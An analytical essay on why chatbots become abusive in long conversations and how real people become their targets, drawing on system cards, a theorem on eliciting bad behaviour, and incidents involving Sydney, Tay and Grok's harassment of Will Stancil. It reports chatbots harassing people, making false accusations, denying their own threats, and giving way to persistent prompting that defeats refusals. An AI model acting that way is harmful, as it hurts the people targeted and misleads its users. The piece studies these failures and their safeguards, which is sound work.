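Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. That component's average score is at most γ, which is negative. Each sentence it generates raises the log-odds that the text came from it by more than β on average.

Under these conditions, there is some text that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

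(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The seven-message example corresponds to an α of 0.001 and a β of log 3. The first term alone gives 6.3 sentences, the point where the odds become even. With ε at 0.1, the full formula gives about ten.

Developers gain little protection by reducing α, because the required length depends on its logarithm. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only another 6.3 sentences. Post-training usually leaves some probability on unwanted text, so by this formula it delays the change but doesn't rule it out. Choosing the best of several replies helps even less. In the example, generating 27 replies each time and showing only the best one would add three sentences to the required length.

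Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability, but its conditions are stricter. The bad component must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes, and it must behave badly after every possible context, including one full of calm refusals. The theorem proves only that a suitable text exists. It does not imply that a long conversation will usually have this effect, since most users' messages are weak evidence of an abusive exchange or no evidence at all. The required text could also be longer than the model can read, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on length could in theory protect a model.

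The theorem also extends to system prompts and conversations, with further assumptions. The amount of text a user needs to elicit the unwanted behavior grows in proportion to the length of a well-behaved system prompt. In a conversation, the model's replies also make the behavior harder to elicit. If a user opens by asking for a racist remark and the model declines, the refusal stays in the context and makes later refusals more likely. Based on measurements of one model, each sentence of a refusal offsets about one and a half sentences from the user.

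That model was the post-trained chat version of Llama 2 13B. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used text from the copy as the context. The chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what their fitted formula predicted. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Even then, some replies still contained attempts to avoid the behaviour.

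Three sentences is probably far too low for ordinary conversations, because an annoyed customer writes much less distinctive text than a copy of the model trained to be disagreeable. In the tests, estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20, so one sentence typically multiplied the odds by at least 150. The behaviours tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, also differ from harassment of a particular person.

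The estimate of β, which measures how easily bad behaviour can be told apart from good, was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. Post-training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also reduce the amount of text needed to bring it back. Wolf and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and one family of models from 2023 is weak evidence for it.

### Why messages do not simply multiply

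The factor of 3 for every message is too simple because the messages in a conversation are not independent. The exact rule compares how likely each message is given the ones before it:

odds after n messages = starting odds × Πᵢ [p(mᵢ | abusive, m₁ … mᵢ₋₁) / p(mᵢ | ordinary, m₁ … mᵢ₋₁)]

Someone who has sent one taunt is likely to send another in either kind of exchange, for instance because two friends are teasing each other, so the second taunt adds less evidence than the first. If the first taunt multiplies the odds by 3 and each later one by only 1.2, the odds pass even at the thirty-third message, rather than at the seventh as they would if every taunt multiplied them by 3. A user who pastes the same sentence repeatedly supplies very little new evidence compared with one who escalates.

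Real models may depart from this rule in the other direction and give repetition too much weight, because they tend to copy what is already in the context.

The example also assumes that a model in an abusive exchange will often join in. A model could reasonably learn this from the web, where people who replied to offensive Reddit comments agreed with them unusually often. But a user's taunts are mainly evidence about the user and much less about whether the other speaker will be abusive too, and post-training can change what the model has learned about how that speaker responds.

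A developer could train the model on long conversations in which the user stays abusive and the assistant stays calm. Suppose this lowers the share of hostile replies to 0.1% in both kinds of exchange. After seven messages, the model still assigns a 69% probability to the exchange being abusive, but the chance of a hostile reply falls from 28% to 0.1%. A model trained on many conversations in which the assistant refuses ten times in a row can also come to treat each of its own refusals as a sign that it is in another such conversation.

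Training examples that contain only one request and one refusal do not directly teach a model to keep refusing. After a dozen hostile messages, a model trained only on short examples has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining about how quarrels continue. Sustained refusals are consistent with the theorem because they break its conditions. The bad component either loses its weight or stops producing bad output after at least some contexts.

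### What happens in longer dialogues

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment on whole dialogues. One language model played the user, writing each message based on the dialogue so far, and a version of DeepMind's Gopher set up as a chatbot replied. In some runs, the researchers gave the user model two example dialogues, drawn from 85 in which a chatbot had been offensive at least seven times. The chatbot was more likely to give offensive replies later in a dialogue when its earlier replies had been offensive.

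The Bayesian account predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence that the earlier replies caused the later ones. A provocative user model would elicit offensive replies from the chatbot throughout a dialogue, while a friendly one would elicit few. Researchers could test whether the earlier replies matter by keeping the user's messages fixed, replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with polite ones, and regenerating only the last reply. The chatbot was also a 2022 model with none of the training that companies now use.

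*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, identified a direction in models' activations that corresponds to the default assistant character. The researchers call a model's position along this direction "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting could move a model away from the assistant end, and models also drifted away from it in some natural conversations.

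The drift in natural conversations matters more here because it suggests that a model can move out of its assistant character without anyone trying to make it do so. A model that has moved away from the assistant end of the direction is not necessarily abusive, since it might be writing as a poet or a medieval monk. The direction is therefore more useful for warning developers that a conversation needs attention than for measuring harassment.

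Drift may also help explain why some Replika users reported that sexual advances continued after they objected. Several flirtatious replies in the context make another one more likely, and a single objection may not outweigh them. Nobody has tested this on Replika, and the app's sales prompts could explain the advances instead.

### Imitation, eagerness to please and fading instructions

In the Bayesian account, a hostile reply imitates the context. A model might also yield to repeated prompting for at least two other reasons. People who rate answers often prefer agreement, so post-training can make a model agree with users too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. The system prompt might also lose influence as the conversation grows, because its instructions become a small, distant part of the context.

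All three explanations predict that a chatbot will give in more often as a hostile conversation continues. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the last reply becomes more or less hostile.

| Change to the conversation | Imitation | Eagerness to please | Fading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hostile text that asks for nothing | More hostile | Little change | Little change |
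| Ask for abuse repeatedly but politely | Slightly more hostile | More hostile | Little change |
| Put a long, harmless chat before one request | Little change | Little change | More hostile |
| Replace the model's hostile replies with polite ones | Less hostile | Little change | Little change |
| Repeat the system prompt at the end | Slightly less hostile | Slightly less hostile | Less hostile |

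The conversation has to stay about as long as before in the cases where the last column lists little predicted change. Another useful case is a rude user who wants a polite answer, because a model that imitates the user would become ruder, while one that is eager to please would stay polite.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating imitation, because the context consisted of disagreeable text rather than a user's repeated demands. Their theory also makes a different prediction about system prompts, treating a polite instruction as evidence whose weight stays fixed even if later messages outweigh it.

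The newest figures on eagerness to please are encouraging, but they are poor evidence on whether persistence leads to harassment. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model abandoned a correct answer to agree with a user's confident but wrong one in 0.04% of cases, compared with 0.01% for Grok 4.5. In a separate test of whether the model would state things it did not believe under pressure to lie, the rate rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. Both tests use questions of fact or belief, and the test of agreement supplies the misleading claim with the question. A model that keeps its correct answer to a sum may still adopt a user's cruel tone, because tone has no correct answer.

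Tests of Claude Opus 5 give some indirect evidence on whether instructions fade during a conversation. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own app improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single exchanges and over several turns. Instructions at the start of the context therefore still had an effect later on, but the comparison does not show whether that effect was weaker after twenty turns than after two.

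More than one of these causes could operate in the same conversation. An angry message gives the model hostile text to imitate and also signals that the user is displeased, and the model's apology then becomes part of the context too. Knowing the main cause would still help a developer choose a remedy. Repeating the system prompt is easy, but it would do little against a habit of pleasing people that the model learned from the reward.

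### Multi-turn tests in the newest system cards

A system card, or model card, is the report on capabilities and safety that a company publishes with a new model. These reports now include multi-turn tests, which check how well the model responds across several messages. Many of these tests simulate people trying to get around the model's safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several relevant tests. The main one measures the share of replies and actions that OpenAI's policies allow in difficult conversations modelled on real ones from ChatGPT. As with OpenAI's hard prompts for GPT-5.4, the scores do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use. Astra performed at least as well as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. It also improved on sexual content in a separate test of protections for users under 18, for whom OpenAI applies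 stricter limits.

In another test, automated attackers adapt each message to the model's previous answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, and considers this promising because the attackers differed from those used in training. It credits new training methods for Astra's resistance, including over longer conversations. OpenAI runs the test without the separate filters that protect the public product, so the result reflects the model alone.

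xAI's test of long attacks covers several kinds of multi-turn attempt. xAI counts the share of attacks in which the model provides help that its rules forbid, and reports 1.0% for Grok 4.6. It gives no figure for Grok 4.5, so there is no trend to read. On more general harmful requests, in six languages, the model complied 0.93% of the time. That figure pools all the major forbidden categories, and xAI does not publish a separate rate for harassment or for sexual text about adults. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still do badly on insults without moving the average much.

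The Grok 4.6 results may not apply to xAI's consumer apps or to X, where the 2025 posts appeared, because the model was not yet available on either when it was released in August 2026. xAI says that some services have extra filters for severe harms, such as self-harm, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual material involving children. Four months before Grok 4.6, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described a refusal test made up of single requests, which could not have detected pressure that builds up over a conversation.

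Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, compares the model with Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn tests. Opus 5.5 did better in conversations about biological weapons, worse in those about tracking people and about influence operations, and similarly in those about child safety and mental health. The decline on tracking is relevant to harassment because a stalker may want both a person's whereabouts and a threatening message. But a model that helps someone find a person won't necessarily write abuse about that person, and vice versa.

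These results cannot be used to rank the companies. xAI reports the share of attacks that succeed, while OpenAI counts a series of repeated attempts as a failure if any one of them succeeds. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, the same model would fail 1% of the time by xAI's measure and 63% of the time by OpenAI's with 100 attempts. The companies also choose their own test conversations and set their own rules about what is forbidden. In addition, xAI tests whether its production safeguards work, while OpenAI leaves its system-level safeguards out of its tests.

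Comparing one company's scores also requires care. OpenAI warns readers against comparing scores across its system cards because the policies, graders and test data change. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn test on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. Results can also differ between tests of the same model. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's standard set of attacks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on a public one.

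A test designed for harassment should report results by turn as well as an overall score, so readers can see whether the failure rate rises between the first message and the twentieth. It should also try the same requests in fresh conversations, because otherwise a high rate at turn twenty could mean that the later requests were harder to refuse. OpenAI's deployment simulation had the advantage of using real conversations, but its overall harassment rate did not separate early replies from late ones.

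### Turn limits

A crude protection is to limit the length of conversations. In February 2023, after Bing's chatbot told some users it loved them and threatened others, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to fifty exchanges a day. It soon relaxed both limits.

In the seven-message example, the probability of an abusive exchange reaches 20% after five messages, so the limit would stop the conversation before the steepest part of the rise. The limit would also help if the cause were the system prompt losing influence as the conversation grows, because the prompt would stay close to the latest message. A developer can therefore benefit from a limit without knowing why long conversations go wrong.

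The protection is weaker than the example suggests, because the number of messages is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Wolf and colleagues' formula uses the number of sentences, not turns, and a user can put ten hostile sentences into one message. A limit also doesn't reduce the chance of a bad reply in a fresh conversation. A user allowed fifty exchanges a day can still have ten conversations of five exchanges each, and the chance of getting at least one bad reply rises with each conversation.

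Limiting conversations to five exchanges mostly harms people who aren't trying to elicit explicit or harassing text. Someone editing a long report or talking through a bereavement loses the conversation after the fifth exchange. Companies now sell chatbots and agents for work that takes hours, so such a limit is hard to defend as a general rule. It remains reasonable for a public account that only needs to answer short questions.

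### Letting the model end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a chat in its consumer apps. Claude was to do this only as a last resort in extreme cases, when a user remained abusive or kept making harmful requests after Claude had tried to redirect the conversation. Anthropic introduced the feature partly as a precaution in case the model has welfare, and not mainly to protect other people from harassment.

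Ending a chat clears the context, as a turn limit does, but without cutting off ordinary long conversations. The user can open a new chat at once, but the earlier pressure no longer affects the replies. This hinders someone who relied on the conversation gradually turning hostile, but not someone who keeps prompting until a rare reply appears.

When a model can end a chat, the decision rests with the same model that is under pressure. A context that makes a hostile reply more likely may also make the model less likely to end the chat, in which case the option adds little protection. Ending the chat should therefore work best early, while the model is still refusing, but it is designed as a last resort and so comes late. An operator could reduce this problem by giving the decision to a separate program that reads the conversation but has not taken part in it.

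A simpler measure is for the program to delete a hostile reply from the context whenever an output filter blocks it. Otherwise the model continues from abuse the user never saw, and in the example, one hostile reply added as much pressure as three or four taunts.

### Monitoring whole conversations

A filter that checks one message at a time has only weak evidence to act on. Each of the seven taunts in the example is only three times as common in abusive exchanges as in others, which would hardly justify blocking it. Together, they multiply the odds that the exchange is abusive by 2,187. A monitor that checks the whole conversation can combine the same evidence the model uses and act before the model's replies change.

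OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals a harmful intention. It also runs these tests with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra made significant gains on all the tests. They do not cover harassment, which can be similarly hard to recognize from one message. A request for a rude limerick about "Anna" may be harmless on its own but alarming after five messages about a colleague of that name who has stopped answering the user's calls.

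The Astra card also describes a system that monitors everything a model does in a task, including its written reasoning. The system checks for misbehaviour by models that use tools, such as exceeding their authority, so it is not evidence that OpenAI monitors chats for harassment in the same way.

Unlike turn limits and ended chats, monitoring across conversations keeps a record of earlier messages when a user starts a new chat. But it requires the operator to store and connect private messages, including some from people describing abuse they have suffered. Restricting the monitor to one conversation protects privacy better, but leaves it with no record of earlier conversations.

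Such a monitor is likely to make the same kind of error as in the simple example. If it counts every message as independent evidence, it will treat thirty mock insults between a user and a chatbot playing a grumpy pirate as overwhelming proof of abuse. To avoid that, it has to learn how much evidence a thirtieth insult adds after twenty-nine others, which requires training examples of long, harmless conversations as well as abusive ones.

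## How real people become the targets

A person's name in the context makes some continuations more likely, as any other words do. Hostile text about that person can come from the training data, from web pages or public posts that a program adds to the context, or from the user's message. The operator's instructions can strengthen the influence of all three, as xAI found in July 2025.

### What comes with a name

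The frequency argument applies to names too. Suppose 40 web pages mention a local official, and hostile text follows her name on 4 of them, or 10%. If an online quarrel adds 60 abusive pages about her, the figure rises to 64%. The same number of abusive pages would not noticeably change the percentage for a head of state who appears on millions. People known mainly for being attacked are therefore especially exposed, although a model may barely learn a name that occurs so rarely. The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) quotes Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor, who describes text that a model memorises as "memorialized in the language model".

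A model may have learned associations with a person's name even if it has learned nothing about the person. In July 2025, Grok linked an X account to a screenshot of a woman and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. When users asked about its remark on the account's surname, Grok replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a series of antisemitic stereotypes. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the account appears to have had nothing to do with the woman, and what looks like the video in the screenshot was on TikTok by 2021, four years before the floods. Hostile text about Jews in the training data was enough to produce such a reply, even if none of it mentioned the account's owner.

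A chatbot can take in hostile text through a web search, without any retraining. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, could search the web when it appeared in February 2023. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists early reports, including one that the chatbot behaved erratically after receiving a news article about itself. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia article*, an encyclopedia-style account, describes the chatbot threatening the philosopher Seth Lazar. It also describes the chatbot accusing an Associated Press reporter of a 1990s murder, on flimsy or invented evidence, after the agency had reported on the chatbot. On X, Grok can take in hostile text without searching, because the thread above a request may already contain it.

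The user can also supply the abuse directly. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted users and then generated offensive posts of its own, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Tay predates today's large language models, so it is better evidence of users' tactics than of how current chatbots work.

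These sources of hostility can reinforce one another. In the earlier example, a conversation starts with odds of 1 to 999 of being abusive. Suppose a much-attacked person's name multiplies those odds by 3, a hostile thread by 10 and a request for abuse by 30.

| Hostile evidence in the context | Probability of an abusive exchange |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.3% |
| Thread only | 1.0% |
| Request only | 2.9% |
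| Name, thread and request | 47% |

The real combined effect would probably be smaller, because people who attract abuse often have hostile threads under their posts, so the name and the thread provide overlapping evidence.

### Kevin Roose's screenshots

On Valentine's Day 2023, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Bing's chatbot, which told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. His article appeared two days later, and many other outlets wrote about it. Roose revisits the episode in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*.

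For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots in which chatbots seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. In 2024, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose, and it produced several bitter paragraphs ending with a declaration of hatred. Llama 3 had no connection with Bing and came out more than a year after the original conversation. In a Longreads extract from his 2024 article, Roose infers that the systems had learned to associate his name with the demise of a famous chatbot.

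Developers need months to collect data and train a model, so hostility in the first weeks more likely came from search results than from training data. By the time Meta trained Llama 3, the articles had been online long enough to enter its training data.

Much of the coverage cast the chatbot as a rejected lover and Roose as the person who exposed it. A model that continues this story in the chatbot's voice will produce resentful text about him. Roose writes that the systems saw him as a threat, but they can produce such text without holding a grudge.

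Even this simpler explanation is unproven. Screenshots that readers chose to send are weak evidence of how often chatbots were hostile. The question to Llama 3 was about feelings, which invites a dramatic answer, and the extract does not establish whether that version could search the web. Researchers could test the explanation by asking several models the same question many times, with search turned off, about Roose and about equally well-known journalists who had never written about Sydney. A model trained only on data from before February 2023 would make a good control. If it were just as hostile to Roose, the articles could not be the cause.

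### Grok, 4 to 11 July 2025

In the Grok episode, xAI changed the chatbot's instructions at least twice within two days. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. On Sunday, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR reports that in the same update, xAI also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

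The other change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when an update to Grok's code unexpectedly restored old instructions. xAI disclosed this only in its later apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

One Tuesday in 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic claims. The same day, users got it to write graphic descriptions of sexual violence against Will Stancil, along with advice on breaking into his home. Stancil is a Minnesota lawyer and civil rights researcher who had run for the state legislature and often argued with extremists on X. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), hundreds of users made such requests, and Stancil had counted hundreds of the resulting posts by the end of the day. Grok had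 previously refused requests of this kind.

The old instructions were live for 16 hours, so the shutdown came at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday. That day, xAI also removed Sunday's line about politically incorrect claims, and X deleted many of the posts. That night, the company announced that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

On Wednesday, Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X's Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok* reports. xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and published a new system prompt.

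Grok also generated a reply to Stancil claiming that Musk had loosened its filters, and later one to Morrow and Eadicicco denying that it had ever threatened him. Neither reply is evidence of what happened, because a chatbot asked about its own behaviour produces a likely continuation of the text, as it does for any other question. Stancil's saved screenshots showed that the denial was wrong.

### The three instructions xAI blamed

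xAI traced the failure to three of the old instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging, without repeating information that was already there.

The company identified these lines through ablations, which test whether a problem goes away when part of a system is removed. It concluded that the instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values in some cases and reinforce any leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. The line about tone and context was especially harmful because it made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused.

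An instruction to match the tone of a thread makes that tone influence the model's next words more strongly. In the numerical example, suppose the instruction raises the factor for a hostile thread from 10 to 100. With all three kinds of evidence present, the probability of an abusive exchange then rises from 47% to 90%, even though the model, name and request are the same. In a friendly thread, the same instruction would make Grok friendlier, so a developer who tested it only on polite conversations could easily miss the danger.

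xAI's statement gave no failure rates, however, and no independent team has checked the tests. The company also had an interest in a cause that it could remove with one update, since a problem in the training data would have taken longer to fix.

### Data, instructions or compliance

Riedl argued that a model must have been trained on conspiracy theories to produce text about them, and mentioned forums such as 4chan as a possible source. Jesse Glass, a researcher at the AI company Decide AI, thought that Grok's training data contained a disproportionate amount of such material. Neither had direct knowledge of what xAI had done.

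Riedl's claim is hard to dispute, because a model has to learn antisemitic tropes somewhere. Glass's claim goes further and is less certain. According to the frequency argument, a model can write fluent abuse without having been trained on an unusual amount of hostile text. Training data also doesn't easily explain why Grok refused to write about Stancil one day and agreed two days later, unless the improvement Musk announced on 4 July included new training.

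The instructions explain the sudden change better. That explanation also fits an earlier failure in May 2025, when Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. But it is unclear how much Sunday's line contributed. Riedl thought it had opened up parts of the network that Grok seldom used, while xAI blamed only the instructions that returned on Monday night. Both changes were in force on Tuesday morning and xAI removed both that day, so their effects can't be separated by timing alone. Posts from Sunday evening and Monday, when only Sunday's line was live, would help show what it did on its own.

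Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant" fits the posts about Stancil, since users had asked for them. But users' persistence alone can't explain how many there were. If Grok had still refused 999 of every 1,000 such requests, 200 abusive posts would have taken about 200,000 requests. Its refusals must have become much less reliable, and Musk's explanation doesn't give the cause. One possible cause is the instruction to follow the tone of earlier posts, so Musk's account and xAI's may largely agree.

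Engadget notes that Grok's antisemitic replies and Nazi references sometimes appeared without anyone asking for them, and over-compliance does not explain those cases. xAI's explanation could cover them if the surrounding posts were hostile, or if the instruction not to fear giving offence was enough by itself to produce them. To check, researchers would need the complete threads, including deleted posts.

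xAI could distinguish among the three explanations by running the July model with and without each set of instructions, on hostile and neutral threads, with and without a request for abuse, and counting the abusive replies in each case.

- If the instructions were the main cause, removing them should restore refusals even when the thread and the request stay the same.
- If Grok was simply too compliant, abuse should appear mostly when a user asks for it, whatever the tone of the thread.
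- If the training data was unusually important, a similar model with less forum text should produce much less abuse under the same instructions.

The third comparison is the least likely to happen because it would require retraining. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily considered it less interesting that people could trick a chatbot into writing terrible things, unless this indicated how it normally performed. xAI has not published Grok's ordinary rate of abuse before and during the update, which would show whether its abusive output was typical.

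Current evidence suggests that the reinstated instructions best explain when Grok produced this text, and that its training data best explains what the text said. This does not show that Grok's training data was worse than other chatbots'.

### "Vulgar" posts in March 2026

Users could still get abuse from Grok on request after its old instructions were removed. In early March 2026, people on X began asking it for "vulgar" posts. Elliott reports in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* that the replies abused Islam and Hinduism and mocked the victims of football disasters. These included the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed eight Manchester United players, and the 1971 disaster that killed supporters at Rangers' Ibrox stadium.

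Two of the posts drew their accusations from different sources. One user asked Grok to attack Diogo Jota, a Liverpool player who had died in a car crash with his brother in July 2025, and the request falsely called Jota his brother's killer. Grok repeated the accusation, according to Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026). Another user asked about Liverpool supporters and the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died, and Grok blamed the supporters. The request, as *Reason* describes it, did not contain that claim, but police had made it at the time, and it circulated for decades before inquests in 2016 found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The model could therefore have learned it in training or retrieved it through a search.

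Over-compliance fits the March posts better than the July 2025 posts, because the reported March examples all followed explicit requests and xAI announced no faulty update. Grok may also have imitated the tone of those requests.

X removed many of the posts. Sky News reported that X's safety teams were urgently investigating, according to Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026). X and xAI did not immediately comment. Mint found no sign of a policy change to prevent similar posts. Liverpool and Manchester United complained, and the UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, warned that companies could face enforcement if they broke the Online Safety Act.

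By early December 2026, neither the government nor Ofcom had announced a penalty for these posts. Ofcom had been investigating X since January over a different issue, sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. In October, Ofcom narrowed that investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open, with no finding that X broke the law.

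In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and assess 85% of it within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X met these targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The targets apply after someone has reported a post, so they do not stop Grok from writing it. A 24-hour average would also have done little for Stancil, who faced hundreds of posts in a single day.

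### How a public reply spreads abuse

When a user asks for abusive text about a colleague in a private chat, only the user sees it unless they send it on. On X, Grok posts its reply in the thread, where the target, the target's acquaintances and strangers can read it. A request that might have remained a private fantasy therefore becomes harassment as soon as Grok replies, without the user having to write or send the abuse.

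Each public success also teaches other users what works. In a hypothetical example, each abusive post inspires an average of 1.5 new requests. If 80% of them succeed, each post leads to 1.2 more, so the number of new posts grows by 20% at every step. If refusals cut the success rate to 40%, each post leads to only 0.6 more, and the spread from a single post dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 posts, including the first.

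Stancil's description fits this pattern. He told the *Star Tribune* that people wanted to push the posts to new extremes and that there was "a mob atmosphere". Grok disturbed him less than the people prompting it, some of whom he thought capable of violence. Weeks earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home.

A chatbot's reply can even invite further abusive requests. On 10 March 2026, a user asked Grok in German for a vulgar "roast", or mocking insult, of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Grok produced abuse of her and her work, followed by a question about whether the user wanted something more extreme or a different target, as Hirt and Luthi (2026) report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*. Chatbots often end replies by offering more help, which in this case amounted to an offer to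 harass someone else.

The operator of a chatbot that replies in public has more options than the operator of a private one. It can hold back a reply about a named person until a filter has checked it, or show the reply only to the user who asked. It can sometimes confirm consent by checking whether a request for a roast comes from the account to be roasted. It can also leave earlier abusive posts out of the model's context so that they don't shape the next answer. None of these measures requires retraining, but a filter that blocks every harsh statement about a named person would also block political criticism and satire.

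### What the law says about generated text

UK law treats the same words differently depending on where they appear. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* explains that AI-generated content shared by users has the same legal status as content written by people, so abusive AI-generated text that users share on X falls under the Act. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that the Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

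Even on X, the duties that protect adults concern illegal content, and cruel posts are not always illegal. After the Hillsborough post, Grok's generated response to critics was that football fans are not a protected group under hate speech law. That response has no legal authority, and Elliott points out that prosecutors have pursued supporters for chants mocking the disaster. It is therefore uncertain whether the March posts broke the law.

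Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, but the offence does not cover written sexual descriptions. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, widened the gap between the rules on images and text by adding offences aimed at image generators, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) reports.

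The same Act also gives ministers a power that could cover text. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, they can bring more chatbots under the online safety rules, but only for illegal content or help with serious offences, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker objected that the proposal contained nothing on enforcement, and that police do not regard a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue.

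The European Commission also opened proceedings against X after the sexualised images appeared, to examine whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. For text, German courts have gone further and decided who is legally responsible for a particular statement, though under national law.

In August 2025, Grok generated a reply to an X user claiming that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied this and went to court. The Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg) banned xAI from repeating the claim in its *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025), with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held xAI responsible because the company ran the Grok account and had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on it. The court gave no weight to their being AI-generated. If anything,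 it thought users would take the claim more seriously because Grok's statements were presented as based on facts.

This was a preliminary injunction, and xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) reached a similar result in its *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026). It prohibited several false claims about a company in a search engine's AI-generated overview, including that the company lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The court rejected other parts of the application.

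Both rulings concern false statements of fact. No court is known to have decided a claim over generated insults or sexual text about a real person. The Hamburg court's reasoning on responsibility for an account could apply to such text, but a court would still have to decide whether the text was unlawful. That decision is easier for a false accusation of murder than for a crude joke about a politician.

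The Swiss case may be a more direct test. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult against persons unknown and asked prosecutors to consider whether X was also responsible. Prosecutors in Bern have opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*. The user, who deleted the post within two days, called it a harmless technical exercise. World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reports that there is no clear case law and that a law professor at St. Gallen thinks the user is the person most likely to be prosecuted.

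Persily expects that any broad restriction in the United States on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would violate constitutional protections, but he thinks a judge might accept a libel or defamation claim against a developer. Such a claim would suit someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime better than it suits Stancil, because readers would not take a violent fantasy as fact. Stancil was considering legal action in July 2025, but no ruling has followed. KQED (2026) reported that a proposed class action against xAI in California over sexualised images was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the company was trying to move it to Texas.

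*Reason* argues that the company should not be held responsible at all, because Grok is a tool that produces nothing without a prompt and users should be free to post tasteless jokes. This is partly persuasive for the Jota post, where a user supplied the false accusation. It is less persuasive for July 2025, when xAI concluded from its own tests that its instructions were to blame, and some of the abuse appeared without a request. The argument also overlooks the difference between a tool that gives text to its user and an account that publishes the text itself. A rule could hold users responsible for what they request and operators for what their accounts publish, without restricting private fiction or lawful satire.
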